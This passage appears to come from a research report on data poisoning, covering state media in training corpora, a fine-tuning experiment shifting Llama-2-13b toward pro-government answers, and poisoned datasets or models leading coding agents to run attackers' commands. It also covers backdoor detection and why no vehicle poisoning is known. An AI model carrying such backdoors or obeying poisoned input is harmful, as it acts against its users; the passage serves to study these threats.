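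Openly run state media provide the fullest evidence for all three steps. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training corpus, with texts that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. It found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%. Commercial models completed distinctive phrases from this material 3–10% of the time, at least as often as they completed general web text.

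Researchers trained Llama-2-13b further on state-coordinated articles. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. The evidence for commercial models is correlational. Human judges rated the answer to a Chinese question as more favourable than the answer to the same question in English in 75.3% of comparisons. This is consistent with an influence from state-coordinated training data, but it could also reflect other differences between Chinese and English text.

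Influencing the model was also easier in this experiment than it would be for an attacker in real pretraining, because the articles came after the model's main training and had no trillion-token corpus to dilute them. Most state media exist to influence human readers, so their presence in a corpus isn't strictly data poisoning, but it does show that a government can shift a model by publishing a lot of text.

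The proportion of poisoned data can rise without extra effort by the poisoner when honest publishers block crawlers. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of state media in the FineWeb training corpora. In English, state media made up only 0.19% of pages in 2025. Within that share, outlets under government control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93%, and much of the latest rise came after independent broadcasters comparable to the BBC blocked crawlers. In Uyghur, state media supplied 17.8% of pages.

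### Poisoned uploads

Public hosting sites let anyone upload a dataset or a finished model. *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft report (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026), discusses how poisoned datasets and saved models can lead coding agents to run an attacker's commands on a victim's computer. This finding shows that such an attack is possible, but a recorded incident would require evidence of an affected user. In a July 2026 demonstration, a security researcher poisoned an openly released model in about an hour for under $100, according to *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026).

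News reports also use "poisoned" for software that attackers have tampered with. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*, describes two malicious versions of a Microsoft software package that appeared on PyPI, the main public library of Python code. The malicious versions stole login credentials for cloud services as soon as Python started. The attackers did not need to influence any model's training.

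### Vehicles and robots

None of these cases involves a vision model for a vehicle or robot. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues wrote that they knew of no real attack on any web-scale dataset.

Lack of motive is probably a large part of the explanation. Artists want to protect their work, activists want to weaken chatbots and generators, and governments want to change opinions. Making a car misread a stop sign serves none of these aims. Someone who wanted to cause a crash could more easily remove a stop sign in one night, endangering human drivers as well, than spend months putting stickers on signs in the hope that a fleet would record them and train on them. Thieves also have a faster method, since malicious software like the package Kovacs describes works at once, whether or not a model is being trained. Poisoning would appeal mainly to an attacker who wanted a hidden fault in many vehicles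 and could wait for it.

Attacks may also have gone unnoticed. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) attributes the difficulty of detection to how rarely backdoored models misbehave. An untriggered backdoor causes no accident to investigate, and a triggered one may look like an ordinary perception error. To recognise it as sabotage, an investigator would have to identify the trigger and trace it to particular training samples.

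Some cases may also never become public. Carlini and colleagues could search CC3M because its list of addresses is public, but outsiders can't run a similar search on a carmaker's recordings. A company that found suspicious clips and deleted them before training would have little reason to announce it.

A rough calculation shows how much the lack of public cases can rule out. If there have been $N$ attacks, and each has a chance $d$ of detection and then a chance $s$ of disclosure, the probability that none is public is

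$$(1 - ds)^N.$$

Suppose the chance of detection, $d$, is 10% and $s$ is 30%, both invented for illustration. Ten attacks would then leave no public case 74% of the time, and a hundred would leave none only 5% of the time. If $d$ were 1% instead, a hundred attacks would leave no public case 74% of the time.
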